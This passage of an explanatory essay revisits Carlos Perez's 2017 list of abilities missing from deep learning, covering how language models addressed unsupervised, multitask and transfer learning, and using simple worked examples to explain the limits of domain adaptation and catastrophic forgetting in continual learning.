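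Perez has a better claim to have been right on a more general point. In 2017 he treated deep learning as the most promising route to AGI and allowed that the missing abilities might emerge from existing mechanisms. Several of them did emerge, but with the help of an important new mechanism, the transformer, which Google researchers published four months after his essay. They designed it for translation, and its wider usefulness became clear only later.

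### The missing abilities of 2017

Of the items on the KDnuggets list, unsupervised learning has changed the most. Perez described it as "predictive learning", and it succeeded through prediction. Given "the cat sat on the", a model guesses the next word, and the text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Noema's *AI Is Evolving — And Changing Our Understanding Of Intelligence* treats the success of language models as evidence that intelligence consists partly in statistical prediction of the future. But Perez had asked for a "solid grasp" of unsupervised learning, and researchers still can't fully explain why predicting text produces so many abilities.

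Multitask learning arrived with language models, since one transformer can do many tasks. Noema describes current models as approaching, and sometimes exceeding, individual human skill on a growing range of cognitive tasks.

Transfer learning is routine too, and can happen within a single prompt. On The Jim Rutt Show, Perez explains how to get a model to imitate a writer it has never encountered. The user supplies several plain sentences, each paired with that writer's version, and the model applies the style to a new sentence without any change to its weights. Rutt, the host, found that examples also helped when he asked a model to put angle brackets around character names in a film script. He estimated that it was right roughly 80% of the time with the instruction alone and 95% with examples.

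Progress on domain adaptation is harder to judge. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, deep learning models struggle to adapt to novelty because they are large curves fitted to data. For example, the straight line that best fits the squares of 1, 2 and 3 is off by at most 0.67 on those numbers, but at 10 it gives about 37 instead of 100. Developers have dealt with much of this problem by collecting more data. Billions of training photographs include both day and night, so a network trained on them no longer has trouble with the change from one to the other. This doesn't show how well a model copes with conditions that are new to it. Novelty alone doesn't stop the best models, which now find mathematical proofs that people had failed to find.

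Continuous learning, now usually called continual learning, remains the least settled. Training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results, with both weights starting at 0. One task requires an output of 4 for the inputs 1 and 1, and training on it brings both weights to 2. Another task requires an output of 1 for the inputs 1 and 0. Training on this task alone lowers the first weight to 1 but leaves the second at 2, because the second input is 0. The network now outputs 3 on the original task. Training on the two examples together would have produced weights of 1 and 3, which satisfy both tasks.

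Developers can avoid much of the forgetting by mixing old material with new, but that makes learning occasional and expensive. A language model's weights normally stay fixed between these rounds of training, so whatever it picks up in the meantime has to be kept as text. Perez and Rutt were both doing this by hand in 2023. Perez had too many prompting techniques to fit in one prompt, so he inserted the relevant ones as he needed them. Rutt's scriptwriting program gave the model compressed descriptions of the scenes it had already written, to keep the next scene consistent with them.

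Models can now read far longer texts and keep notes, which works well for facts. A model that reads a note about a customer's preferred report layout will behave much like one that remembers it. It is less clear that notes can replace practice, since a person who has read a detailed account of riding a bicycle still has to learn to ride one. Noema predicts that future, more sophisticated AI will learn continuously and interactively, as people do.
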